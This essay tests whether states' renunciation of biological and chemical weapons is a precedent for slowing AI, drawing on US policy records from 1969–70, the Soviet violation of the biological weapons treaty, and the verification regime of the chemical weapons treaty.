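# The renunciation of biological and chemical weapons as a precedent for slowing AI

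## Grace's example and her caveat

Nearly every government has promised by treaty never to make or keep biological or chemical weapons. That record can serve as a precedent for slowing the development of artificial intelligence (AI), because states gave up a dangerous technology within their reach and perhaps could do something similar again. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, included both kinds of weapon in a list of valuable technologies that the world has held back from. In the same line, she said that the weapons may never have been worth having, which could invalidate the example.

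### The essay and its two kinds of technology

Grace is the lead researcher at AI Impacts, a project that studies how human-level AI would affect the world. She founded it in 2014 with Paul Christiano, according to the EA Forum's *AI Impacts* entry, and it is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Much of its work is historical. In a 2023 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she gave the example of checking how fast cotton gins improved to help judge whether technologies in general advance in jumps.

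Grace begins her essay, published on 22 December 2022, with a puzzle about her own circle. People who feared that AI might kill everyone had spent a decade and a half on hugely ambitious plans to make it safe, yet most of them dismissed the idea of slowing it down. By slowing down, Grace means reducing AI progress overall, shifting effort from riskier work to safer work, or halting some kinds of work until researchers can be confident that it is safe. She tentatively guesses that slowing down is wise, but her main claim is only that people should think about it.

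Grace suspects that one obstacle is a belief that technology follows a fixed path, so that holding back any part of it would be both futile and extreme. In a note she connects this belief with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", which holds roughly that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could give them. She replies that the world "barely pursues any technologies", and sorts the neglected ones into two groups.

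Grace calls the first group "sucky technologies", meaning those with no value to anyone who might make them. One of her examples is a machine that spreads caviar on roads, which nobody has to forbid because nobody wants it. She also includes any AI that would probably destroy the world as soon as someone asked it to do a task, since building it would be terrible for its builders too. People might still build such an AI by mistake, but no deep economic force would pull them towards it.

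Her second group, "extremely valuable technologies", has to carry more weight, because plenty of people expect even dangerous AI to be profitable. For this group she looks for technologies with substantial economic value where research or uptake seems far slower than it could be, and where the reason is concern about safety or ethics. Her examples include nuclear energy, human cloning, new recreational drugs and a long American ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that she says kills 500,000 people a year. The fifth entry reads, in full:

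> Nuclear, biological, and maybe chemical weapons (or maybe these just aren't useful)

Grace's caveat contains two maybes. The first applies only to chemical weapons, and she does not explain it. The second, on the most natural reading, applies to the whole entry and weakens it far more. To belong on this list, a technology must be valuable and must have been held back for reasons of safety or ethics. If the weapons aren't useful, they aren't valuable, and giving them up takes no restraint. Elsewhere in the essay, Grace points out that the whole world coordinates to eat almost no sand, which takes little effort because hardly anyone wants to eat it. If the second maybe is right, the ban on germ warfare is a similar case, and the weapons belong in the first group rather than the second.

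(Nuclear weapons are an awkward member of the entry for a different reason: several states built them in large numbers and still have them. The renunciations concern the other two kinds.)

Grace introduces the list as a guess, so it would be unfair to treat the entry as a worked-out historical claim. She credits some of the inspiration to GPT-3, an early language model, and some to the researcher Matthijs Maas. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Maas argued that states and scientists have delayed or abandoned a surprising number of strategically promising technologies, but his collection was a longlist of about 160 candidate cases, many of which he said needed much more analysis. When a host of Hear This Idea asked Grace for risky technologies that people had successfully slowed, she talked about the 1970s moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, not about weapons. Biologists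 had paused to consider whether to put cancer-causing genes into a common gut bacterium, though Grace was unsure how dangerous the experiments had been.

This entry is worth examining mainly because, of the eleven, it is the most relevant to the usual objection to slowing AI. Grace takes the objection from the blogger Scott Alexander: if careful people in the United States slow AI down, less careful people elsewhere will develop it first, and an agreement to prevent this would have to include countries that are large, frightening and hard to talk to. Unlike strep vaccines, weapons might decide wars, and a government that gives one up runs the risk that a rival has kept it. If states really did renounce something useful under those conditions, this entry is a better answer to Alexander than any other on the list.

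The answer matters more now than it did in 2022. A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, calls Grace's essay "seminal" and reports that slowing AI has since become far more popular among people worried about the technology. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) also quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, a leading AI company, hoping that voluntary slowdowns will "become commonplace" until developers share a standard of safety.

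### The weapons and the dates

A biological weapon is a living agent, such as a bacterium or virus, that someone has prepared and can deliver to cause disease in people, animals or crops. Its distinctive feature is that it reproduces. *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ... Weapons* (Tuzmukhamedov, 2021), a legal introduction to the 1972 treaty, cites a 1970 report to the World Health Organization that defined such agents by their "multiplication within the target organism".

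A chemical weapon is a toxic chemical used to kill or injure. In *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the chemical treaty, groups the main agents by their effect on the body. Choking agents such as chlorine make the lungs fill with fluid, and blister agents such as mustard burn the skin, eyes and airways. Blood agents such as hydrogen cyanide keep cells from using oxygen. Nerve agents such as sarin and VX block an enzyme that the nervous system depends on, and a few milligrams of VX can kill.

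Toxins fall between chemical and biological weapons. They are poisons made by living organisms, such as ricin from the castor bean, but they are not themselves alive. They cannot multiply in the body or pass from one victim to the next. According to Tuzmukhamedov, they are also more stable than living agents and so easier to handle. Both the chemical and biological weapons treaties ban them, and the OPCW counts them as both kinds of weapon when someone holds or uses them in breach of the treaties.

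The distinction matters for the caveat. A poison harms the people it reaches, while some living agents go on spreading from person to person afterwards, possibly back to the side that released them. Two weapons that differ this much could easily differ in usefulness, and "maybe these just aren't useful" might turn out true of one and false of the other. Governments did not treat them alike either, as the main dates show:

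- 1925: The Geneva Protocol bans the use in war of poison gas and of "bacteriological methods of warfare". The original proposal covered only gas, and Poland suggested adding germs, as Tuzmukhamedov recounts. States remain free to make and store both.
- 25 November 1969: The United States gives up biological weapons. Nixon (1969), in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, limits the country's future biological work to defence. On chemical weapons he promises only that the United States will not use them first.
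- 10 April 1972: The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opens for signature. It enters into force on 26 March 1975 and, by the count in UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the United Nations disarmament office, now has 189 member states.
- 13 January 1993: The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opens for signature. It enters into force on 29 April 1997, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*.

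On the day of his announcement, Nixon also told officials to stop using the term "Chemical and Biological Warfare" and to refer to two separate programmes. The order is the first item in the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). The treaties banning biological and chemical weapons came more than two decades apart. The two renunciations are therefore different precedents and need to be judged separately.

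A renunciation here means a state's declared decision, alone or by treaty, to stop making and holding a kind of weapon. The Geneva Protocol does not qualify, because a state that signed it could still stockpile mustard gas without violating it.

### A stricter test

After the essay, AI Impacts set out to study cases like those on Grace's list more carefully, calling them "resisted technological temptations". Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as cases in which an actor could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of concerns about harms "that wouldn't directly affect that actor".

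AI Impacts uses a narrower criterion than Grace, who requires only that a technology be valuable and that people give it up for safety or ethics. AI Impacts also requires the harm to fall mainly on others, because it is studying when ethics, or risk to strangers, can outweigh a large and concrete incentive. Weapons might fail this test because they offer no advantage, which is Grace's caveat. They might also offer an advantage but endanger their owner's own soldiers and citizens, in which case giving them up is ordinary prudence. Nixon's 1969 warning that germ warfare might cause global epidemics is hard to classify because a global epidemic would reach Americans too.

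AI Impacts has studied three cases in depth, and none of them is a weapon. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough orders of magnitude for what was at stake:

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments that would have to come first |
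| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
| Vaccine challenge trials (infecting volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine) | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1,000,000 lives for COVID-19 | Ethics boards get the blame for harm and little credit for benefits |

Further down, the same page lists "various weapons", along with airships and fracking, among plausible cases that AI Impacts had not investigated. It specifies nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and land mines, with the qualification "in some countries and at some times". The page last changed in October 2023, so AI Impacts had still not investigated Grace's example ten months after she offered it.

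The three finished studies help show what a check would involve. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of their lessons, the biggest reason for doubt is that nobody can say who was tempted. Society would have gained trillions of dollars from faster vaccines, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have, so the temptation might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. With weapons, the benefit would fairly obviously go to the state that owns them, but its size is uncertain.

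The same summary mentions biological weapons once, in a footnote that doesn't help the case for the precedent. AI Impacts says there that social norms have limits, because governments will do things the public finds unethical if they think they can do them in secret. It gives Soviet research on biological weapons as the best example that came to mind.

### Three premises

Grace never sets the example out as a formal argument; it is one line in a list. Spelled out, it needs three premises:

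1. Biological and chemical weapons were useful, so states lost something by renouncing them.
2. States really did give them up.
3. AI is similar enough to these weapons for their history to show that people could slow AI too.

The conclusion is only that slowing a useful and dangerous technology is possible, not that it is likely or would be a good idea. Even so, each premise faces a serious objection.

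Grace's caveat goes against the first. Since weapons have no economic value in the usual sense, the relevant measure is military usefulness, meaning what a weapon adds, after costs, to what its owner could already do with its other weapons. That can vary between owners. A state with a nuclear arsenal might gain very little from a plague bomb that would tempt a poorer state, in which case its renunciation would prove much less than the poorer state's.

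The Soviet Union's conduct challenges the second premise, because it joined the BWC and secretly kept a large offensive programme going. A treaty that one of the two superpowers was violating is a questionable model of restraint, though we can't infer from the violation what the other members did.

As for the third, AI is useful, and the people building it expect to be paid. AI Impacts thought that particular actors could capture the value of AI more easily than the value of nuclear power or geoengineering, and pointed to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI. If biological and chemical weapons were worthless, their history is little evidence about whether people would give up something that so many want.

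The objections are also in tension with each other. Soviet cheating weakens the second premise but gives some support to the first, because a government is unlikely to run a large illegal programme for a weapon it considers worthless. The Soviet government may, however, have misjudged the weapon's value or believed that the Americans were cheating too. The more thoroughly states kept their promises, the more reason there is to suspect that they gave up little of value. The precedent works only if at least one state gave up one of these weapons even though the weapon was worth having.

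## Were the weapons useful?

The United States in 1969 is the best test of whether a state has given up a weapon worth having, because its officials debated the value of biological weapons for months and many of their papers are now public. The officials did not all mean the same thing by "useful", so this section separates three senses. A weapon is useful on the battlefield if it helps one army beat another. It is useful as a strategic threat if its owner can use it to kill, or credibly threaten to kill, a large share of another country's people. It is an advantage over rivals if its owner is still better off after they respond, perhaps by building the same weapon. Biological weapons were of little use on the battlefield and rather useful as a strategic threat, but they gave a rich nuclear power little advantage over its rivals.

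### The review of 1969

Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, asked for an immediate review of the chemical and biological programmes. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, then recommended National Security Study Memorandum 59, which told the departments to study the programmes, how the armed forces meant to use the weapons, and how these affected relations with allies. The Pentagon was late with its share. According to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, an official list of the review's papers, Kissinger had to extend the deadline to 5 October.

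The Pentagon was also divided. Laird's civilian staff wanted to keep only defensive biological research, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, wanted to keep the biological weapons. They also disagreed about chemical weapons. Kissinger's staff told him in the National Security Council's *Talking Points Prepared for the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs* that only the Joint Chiefs favoured preparing for full-scale chemical war, which would cost at least $2–3 billion. The civilians thought a much smaller capability would deter an attack.

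For a meeting on 30 October, the National Security Council staff condensed the study to ten pages. They described germ weapons as cheap and extremely potent, but hard to control and unreliable, and concluded that the lethal ones had "no clearly defined military utility". Lethal weapons would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war, and they were too slow for retaliation, since the victim would have to detect the attack, strike back and then wait for the enemy to fall ill. Agents meant to sicken people without killing them were slightly more useful, because they might help in a first strike on a poor country with no defences and no means of escalating.

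Vincent McRae, of the White House science office, made much the same case at the meeting, saying that the armed forces would rarely choose a germ weapon because of the incubation period and the uncertain human response. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, suggested that a temporary illness might help in capturing an island. His stronger points were that germ weapons were highly effective against civilians, and that a strict nuclear treaty might leave the country facing a strong Soviet germ capability with nothing to match it. The minutes, in the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), also record that Kissinger asked whether countries could acquire germ weapons before nuclear ones, and that everyone agreed they could.

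Nixon heard the arguments on 18 November, at a meeting whose minutes appear in Mauroni (2014), *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, a collection of government documents. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued for keeping the germ programme as insurance, mainly because it was cheap. It cost $7 million a year, Soviet capabilities were hard to check, and a closed production plant would need two or three years to reopen. But Wheeler also said that a germ attack would call for a massive conventional or nuclear response, which left little need to retaliate with germ weapons.

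Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, pointed out that the first victims might take two weeks to fall ill and that retaliation might take another two. He added that scientists did not know how such a disease would spread. Wheeler then largely conceded, saying that the Joint Chiefs did not feel as strongly about germs as about gas and wanted a minimal defensive programme. Laird, who spoke later, went further and said that germ weapons had no deterrent value, whereas chemical weapons were necessary for deterrence.

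A week later Nixon gave up biological weapons. In public he spoke of uncontrollable consequences and the health of future generations, and left out the military arguments that had filled the meetings.

### Did Washington give up anything valuable?

So far, the record supports Grace's caveat. The same officials reviewed biological and chemical weapons in the same months. They gave up the biological weapons, which they thought marginal, and kept the chemical weapons, which they thought they needed. In the decision memorandum, which the U.S. State Department has published, Kissinger wrote that the chemical programme was to deter chemical attack and to retaliate if deterrence failed. The United States held roughly 30,000 tons of lethal chemical agents, while Wheeler measured the biological stockpile in pounds. Nixon also kept the chemical stocks in West Germany, even though Kissinger's staff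 warned that they could cause friction with the Germans.

However, the officials may have been wrong about biological weapons. Jonathan Tucker, then a fellow at the Hoover Institution, argued in *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000) that Nixon's stated reasons were "demonstrably false". Field trials had shown that the agents were fairly predictable in a wide range of conditions, and a 1964 series in the Pacific had demonstrated that an attack on an entire city's population was feasible. None of the agents in the American arsenal passed from person to person, so they could not have started the global epidemic that Nixon warned about. The minutes don't show anyone correcting DuBridge when he told Nixon that nobody knew how a disease would spread.

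The disagreement is partly about what the trials could establish. Tests on animals leave some doubt about the effects on people, as McRae pointed out. Still, Tucker's evidence that the weapons threatened cities is strong. It is weaker evidence that they were useful on the battlefield, because soldiers can keep fighting until they fall ill, which may take a week.

Not everyone thought that nuclear weapons made biological weapons redundant. Both superpowers had advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s, according to *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009). The Soviet government, which had its own nuclear arsenal, went on to build a far larger biological weapons programme than the American one.

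Tucker thinks it plausible that Washington renounced a weapon that could threaten cities because defence planners feared hostile poor countries would acquire germs as a "poor man's atomic bomb". On this reading, Nixon's government knew that the weapons could kill on a huge scale but used the renunciation to signal to other governments that they were not worth the effort.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who wrote papers on the subject for Kissinger, says he came to a similar view in 1963. An officer at Fort Detrick, the army's biological laboratory, had told him that germs would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear bombs. Meselson thought this was an excellent reason not to develop them. As he explains in the Statecraft interview *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, the United States was better off if strategic weapons were so expensive that nobody else could afford them.

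It is unclear how much this argument influenced Nixon. The briefing papers for the October and November meetings give reasons for and against each option, but the danger of encouraging poorer countries is not among them. The October discussion came closest to it when Kissinger asked who could get germ weapons first.

If the argument did carry weight, it gives the precedent only limited support. It implies that the weapons were powerful, so the caveat is false if taken literally. But it also implies that renouncing them was a good bargain for the United States, which already had one way of destroying cities and gave up another in return for some hope that poorer countries would never acquire any.

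Low usefulness also fails to explain why Nixon renounced the weapons when he could have neglected them. Kissinger remarked in October that the programme's low priority was already a kind of tacit arms control, and $7 million a year was trivial for the Pentagon. His staff's reason for going further was the political damage, which they judged "unacceptable" for a full germ capability. Tucker adds that Nixon was under attack for using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, and may have hoped to deflect the criticism while keeping the option to modernise the chemical arsenal. Public disgust therefore probably contributed to the decision, but the weapons had only half-hearted defenders.

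### The toxin decision

Nixon's announcement left open whether toxins, which are poisons made by living organisms, counted as biological or chemical weapons. On 31 December 1969, Kissinger issued *National Security Study Memorandum 85*, which ordered a separate study of toxins, including their military utility.

At a meeting on 29 January 1970, Kissinger asked what toxins were good for. McRae replied that masks gave good protection against them, so they were mainly useful for surprise attack. The United States had already promised not to use chemical weapons first, and an enemy who began a toxin war would presumably have masks. Vannoy defended toxins by arguing that nobody knew enough to decide. He said the armed forces had paid little attention to them and they might yet prove to be "the best thing we have". According to the minutes that Mauroni reprints, Kissinger told the group that he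 was not convinced of toxins' military utility but did not like to rule out all work on them. Gerard Smith, the director of the arms control agency, wanted to renounce them entirely. He wrote in *U.S. Policy on Toxins* that the case for being able to retaliate with toxins was "not persuasive" and that the political costs were too high.

According to Meselson, Kissinger recommended a compromise that would ban toxins made by organisms but allow identical ones made by chemists. In February, Nixon renounced all toxins. Kissinger later told Meselson that only one section of Meselson's memo had mattered to the president, the one about Nixon's authority and credibility. That section borrowed a line from a *Washington Post* writer who asked how Nixon could renounce nerve gas and then accept botulism. Kissinger also said, in cruder words, that nobody cared about toxins anyway.

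The toxin decision is somewhat better evidence of restraint than the germ decision. Nixon gave up toxin weapons before anyone had found out what they could do, overruling the Joint Chiefs and going beyond his own adviser's proposal, to keep an earlier promise believable. But he gave up little, because the government held less than 15 pounds of lethal toxins, for research, and had no means of producing them in quantity.

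### Gas on the battlefield

Chemical weapons are a harder case for the caveat, because American officials did consider them useful. But the historian Bret Devereaux argues in *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?*, a 2020 essay on his blog ACOUP, that the best armies have mostly avoided gas since the First World War because it works badly for them.

Devereaux first argues that protection against gas is cheap. A modern gas mask costs about $270 and a protective suit about $200, together less than a soldier's rifle, but no armour that a soldier can carry will stop a one-ton bomb. Gas also hinders movement. Today's strongest armies survive by hiding and win by moving faster than the enemy can respond, which Devereaux, following the scholar Stephen Biddle, calls the "modern system". Agents that linger on the ground obstruct the army that fired them, and those that disperse quickly are expensive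 and degrade in storage. Devereaux judges gas against the same quantity of high explosive, and he thinks the explosive is more effective.

The First World War mostly supports him. Armies fired tens of thousands of gas shells, but these did not kill a large proportion of the men they hit. Devereaux reads the casualty figures as showing that explosives did more damage than gas for the same weight. Gas was one of many attempts to break the deadlock in the trenches, but tanks and new infantry tactics succeeded and gas did not.

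Gas can also hamper an army without causing casualties, because troops who expect it have to fight in masks and heavy clothing. The National Security Council staff's basic rationale for keeping lethal chemicals was that a reply in kind would impose the same burden on the attacker. Protection, though cheap, only helps an army that has bought it. More than fifty years after the first big gas attacks, McRae told the October meeting that American forces, among the richest in the world, had no protective clothing or decontamination equipment at air bases in Europe, and that a chemical attack could put the attack aircraft there out of action.

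Devereaux accepts that gas can still be useful when two weaker armies fight. His main example is the Iran–Iraq war of 1980–1988, which, together with Iraq's attacks on its own people, accounted for the largest use of chemical weapons since 1918. After its war of movement failed, Iraq used gas to stop massed Iranian infantry and later to open the way for its own attacks. Some Iranian units reportedly did not have enough rifles, let alone gas masks. Devereaux treats the episode as a product of weakness on both sides. That seems right, but it limits his conclusion a good deal. The Iraqi government found gas worth using in a major war, and gas was also militarily useful to the many governments whose armies are more like Iraq's than America's.

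Wheeler offered fear of retaliation as another explanation for why armies so rarely use gas. He told Nixon that no country had ever started using it against a nation that also had it, and cited the Italians in East Africa and the Egyptians in Yemen, who used it against enemies without it. Iraq's attacks on a badly equipped enemy fit Wheeler's explanation about as well as Devereaux's, so they aren't evidence for one over the other.

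Devereaux replies that in the Second World War nearly every major power stockpiled gas, and none found a good occasion to use it on the battlefield. He finds it hard to believe that Stalin, with the German army at the gates of Moscow, held back out of conscience or fear of escalation. But the threat of retaliation can deter even when retaliation would be no worse than the war already under way. As Wheeler reasoned, if the enemy can answer with gas, both armies end up in masks and neither gains. Even a desperate commander then has little reason to start. This threat does not always prevent gas warfare, since in the First World War both sides kept gassing each other for years after one of them had started.

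Tucker gives more weight to the taboo, though he writes mainly about biological weapons. He notes that attempts to outlaw toxic weapons go back to the Middle Ages, and thinks they arose because people have an innate aversion to poison and disease and because such weapons kill civilians more readily than soldiers. He was reviewing a history of the American programme by the writer Ed Regis, who rejected this explanation. Regis thought biological weapons were "exceedingly poor weapons" because they are silent, invisible and slow. He saw nothing uniquely repugnant in them, since death from an infection is no more painful than death from a bullet wound. Regis may be right that people shouldn't find these weapons especially repugnant, but that doesn't show that governments ignore the repugnance people feel.

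The taboo is hard to separate from the military calculation. Devereaux himself counts lost diplomatic support and demoralised troops among the drawbacks of using gas, and Kissinger's staff thought the political damage from a first-use policy would be "prohibitively great". These drawbacks exist largely because people abhor the weapons. If they count in judging usefulness, then gas is useless partly because of restraint that earlier generations built up, and its uselessness is a weaker objection to the precedent.

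The American production of new chemical shells between 1987 and 1990 fits Devereaux's account least well. He believes that both superpowers had more or less concluded by the end of the Cold War that gas offered them no real advantage. Yet Reagan persuaded Congress to restart production, as Mauroni recounts, and the army got "binary" shells, designed to be safer to store and handle. Devereaux could answer that armies often look for a use for weapons they already have. In the 1970s, the State Department had already thought the case for binary weapons "sufficiently questionable", as Rush put it in *NSSM 157 (Review of United States Position on Chemical Weapons Prohibition)*.

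However, high explosive could not do everything the new shells were meant to do. On Mauroni's account, each superpower needed chemical weapons to deter the other from using its own, and that need lasts only as long as the other side has them. The first President Bush cancelled the programme in anticipation of a global treaty. A state loses very little by giving up a deterrent if its rival really does give it up at the same time.

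## Did states really give them up?

The United States gave up both kinds of weapon, and no good evidence has emerged that it broke its word. The Soviet Union signed the same ban on biological weapons while secretly expanding its programme. Whether most other governments gave up their weapons is easier to judge for chemical weapons, because that treaty has inspectors and the biological one does not.

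### A ban without inspectors

Members of the BWC promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. Under its general purpose criterion, the treaty covers any agent or toxin in types or quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", rather than a fixed list of germs. A vaccine company may grow anthrax bacteria, and an army may keep enough to test its masks, but growing the same bacteria to fill bombs is a violation.

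Because the rule names no agents, it covers ones that nobody had thought of in 1972. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (Giordano, 2025) credits this breadth with helping the treaty outlast decades of scientific progress. The drawback is that outsiders can't see what a plant is for. One that brews vaccine looks much like one that brews weapons, so an accusation easily turns into an argument about intent.

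Britain, which proposed the treaty, wanted it to include on-site checks and a ban on research. American and Soviet negotiators removed both, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). The Soviet Union had long refused to admit foreign inspectors. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons, and its officials thought they could answer a germ attack with other weapons. It had little reason to insist on checks, because even an unchecked promise from other countries was a gain.

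A member that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, which may investigate. But the Soviet Union was a permanent member of the Council and could have vetoed an investigation of itself, as Russia still can. In the 1990s, the treaty's members negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories.

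### The Soviet programme

Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas spent more than a decade on the fullest history of the Soviet biological weapons programme, published in 2012. They interviewed scientists who had worked in the programme and obtained some documents from the Communist Party's Central Committee, but the military archives are still closed.

The Soviet biological weapons programme dated from 1928. At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet government signed the BWC, the Central Committee approved what Leitenberg calls a massive expansion. A top-secret edict that year also ordered the creation of Biopreparat, as Zilinskas (2016) recounts in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. Biopreparat was nominally civilian, and the country's large drug and food-supplement industry gave it a plausible cover, but it reported to a directorate of the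 defence ministry.

Leitenberg counted 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in the Soviet network formed by Biopreparat and the institutes of three ministries. At least seven or eight plants were ready for wartime production, and together they could have begun making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people at its peak, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

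An accident nearly exposed the Soviet biological weapons program in April 1979, when anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory. The dispute lasted until after the Soviet collapse, when Matthew Meselson, who had advised Kissinger, took a team to the city.

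The team worked out where the victims had been in the days before they fell ill and published the results in *Science* in 1994. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site. Livestock had died farther along the same line, and the wind had blown in that direction shortly before the outbreak. Bad meat would not have caused illness in a line downwind of the site, so the team concluded that anthrax had escaped from it. Outsiders took fifteen years to establish the cause, even though the accident happened in a large city, largely because nobody had the right to go there and investigate.

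Defectors revealed far more than the Sverdlovsk outbreak had. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a major institute, fled to Britain in 1989 and described a programme ten times larger than Western intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Ken Alibek, another senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1992.

Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close its biological weapons programme. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, but Leitenberg points out that Politburo papers prove he knew about it. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes documents in which the Soviet leadership debated how to keep up the deception.

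Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and had broken the treaty. He promised to end it but left the officials who had run it in their posts. That September, Russia agreed to let American and British visitors into its military biological laboratories, but negotiations over the visits collapsed in 1996. Western aid opened the Biopreparat sites and helped convert them to civilian work, but three military laboratories stayed closed, and nobody outside Russia knows whether or when the offensive work there stopped. Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia has officially maintained that the Soviet Union did only defensive research.

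### Why Moscow cheated

One explanation is that Soviet leaders thought Nixon's renunciation was a hoax, which American intelligence had given them some reason to believe. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After the renunciation in November 1969, they used a double agent to report that a secret germ weapons programme was continuing, without telling other parts of the government. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year. Garthoff (2000) asked in *Polyakov's Run* whether the deceivers had been "a little too clever".

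The timing fits, since the Central Committee approved the expansion a few months later. But Leitenberg concludes from interviews with former Soviet officials and programme managers that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. He adds that the Central Committee papers contain no mention of it. Those papers date from 1986 to 1992, however, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. His book with Zilinskas suggests that the false reports may have had a smaller effect, leading the Soviet Union to expand its work on anthrax.

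Soviet officials were suspicious too. Every former weapons scientist the two historians interviewed had attended KGB briefings about a continuing American programme. When the Soviet health minister toured former American germ laboratories in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the Americans had stopped but may not have passed this on. Many people lower down probably believed the hoax, which suited anyone who wanted the Soviet programme to grow.

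Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, worried that Soviet biology was falling behind and wanted money for genetic engineering. Colleagues credited him with saying that nobody would pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine. Even so, nearly all the scientists he interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the most influential person behind the expansion of the Soviet biological weapons program, and several said he had no personal interest in weapons.

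General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military side, did believe in germ weapons. In the late 1960s he faced a group in the defence ministry who thought that they were ineffective and that the growing nuclear arsenal made them unnecessary. Moscow had much the same argument as Washington but came to the opposite decision. The American Joint Chiefs had been half-hearted about the weapons, whereas their Soviet supporters included a committed general and a scientist who had impressed Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader. Brezhnev's Politburo also seldom questioned what the military asked for.

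A third explanation is that the General Staff thought the weapons would help win a war. The interviewees suggested that one purpose was to attack the survivors of a nuclear exchange, so that the United States would not recover faster than the Soviet Union. Many named China as a target, because its huge population worried Soviet planners. But none of them had clearance to see the war plans. The surviving evidence comes mostly from the civilian scientists, so it probably overstates the importance of their lobbying and understates that of the generals' reasoning.

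### What the cheating shows about usefulness

The Soviet programme is weaker evidence that biological weapons were useful than its size suggests. By 1990 it had tested 13 agents and ways of delivering them, but Leitenberg found that the delivery systems could not reach the United States beyond Alaska. He saw no evidence for the biological missile warheads that others had reported. A secret weapon also can't deter anyone, and Zilinskas notes that Moscow gave up any deterrent value when it signed the BWC and hid the programme. The remaining use was surprise attack, mainly on Europe or China. The programme may have employed tens of thousands of people for twenty years without anyone at the top having decided what the weapons were for.

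Even so, officials in Moscow funded the programme at considerable diplomatic risk, though they already had thousands of nuclear warheads. Grace's caveat therefore can't rest on a consensus among the people who owned the weapons.

The United States suspected from 1980 that the Soviet Union was violating the treaty, but it did not go back to making biological weapons, even though Reagan restarted the production of chemical shells in the same decade. The most likely reason is that American officials still thought they needed chemical weapons for deterrence but not biological ones. They also did not know how large the Soviet programme was until Pasechnik told them. Resuming production would have meant leaving or breaking the treaty, and would have given poorer countries reason to think biological weapons were worth having.

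The United States kept to its renunciation despite strong suspicion, and later proof, that its main rival was cheating. It could do so safely only because its other weapons covered the same threats, which limits how far its example answers the objection that no state can hold back unless all do.

### The chemical treaty

The CWC also uses a general purpose criterion, but its members agreed to verification as well. Each new member must declare its chemical weapons and the plants that made them. OPCW inspectors check the declaration against what they find, seal the stocks and watch the state destroy them. They also routinely visit commercial plants that handle certain chemicals with both military and civilian uses, because a factory that makes pesticide ingredients could start making nerve agents.

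A member that suspects another of hiding something can demand a challenge inspection, at short notice, of any site on the other's territory. The accused state cannot veto the inspection, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's executive council can stop it. No member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. An accuser may fear that inspectors will arrive after the evidence is gone and so appear to clear the suspect.

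The supervised destruction worked, though slowly. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, the world's largest, in 2017. The United States eliminated the world's last declared stockpile in July 2023, when it destroyed a rocket filled with sarin in Kentucky, eleven years after the latest deadline the treaty allowed. American officials had valued chemical weapons much more than biological ones, so destroying them is better evidence of real renunciation than Nixon's closing of the germ programme. Inspections helped make the destruction possible by letting each side watch the other disarm.

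### Syria and Russia

Syria joined the CWC in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. By 2014, the OPCW had verified the destruction of everything Syria had declared. Bashar al-Assad, Syria's president, nevertheless went on using chemical weapons to stay in power, as Koblentz (2026) describes in *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

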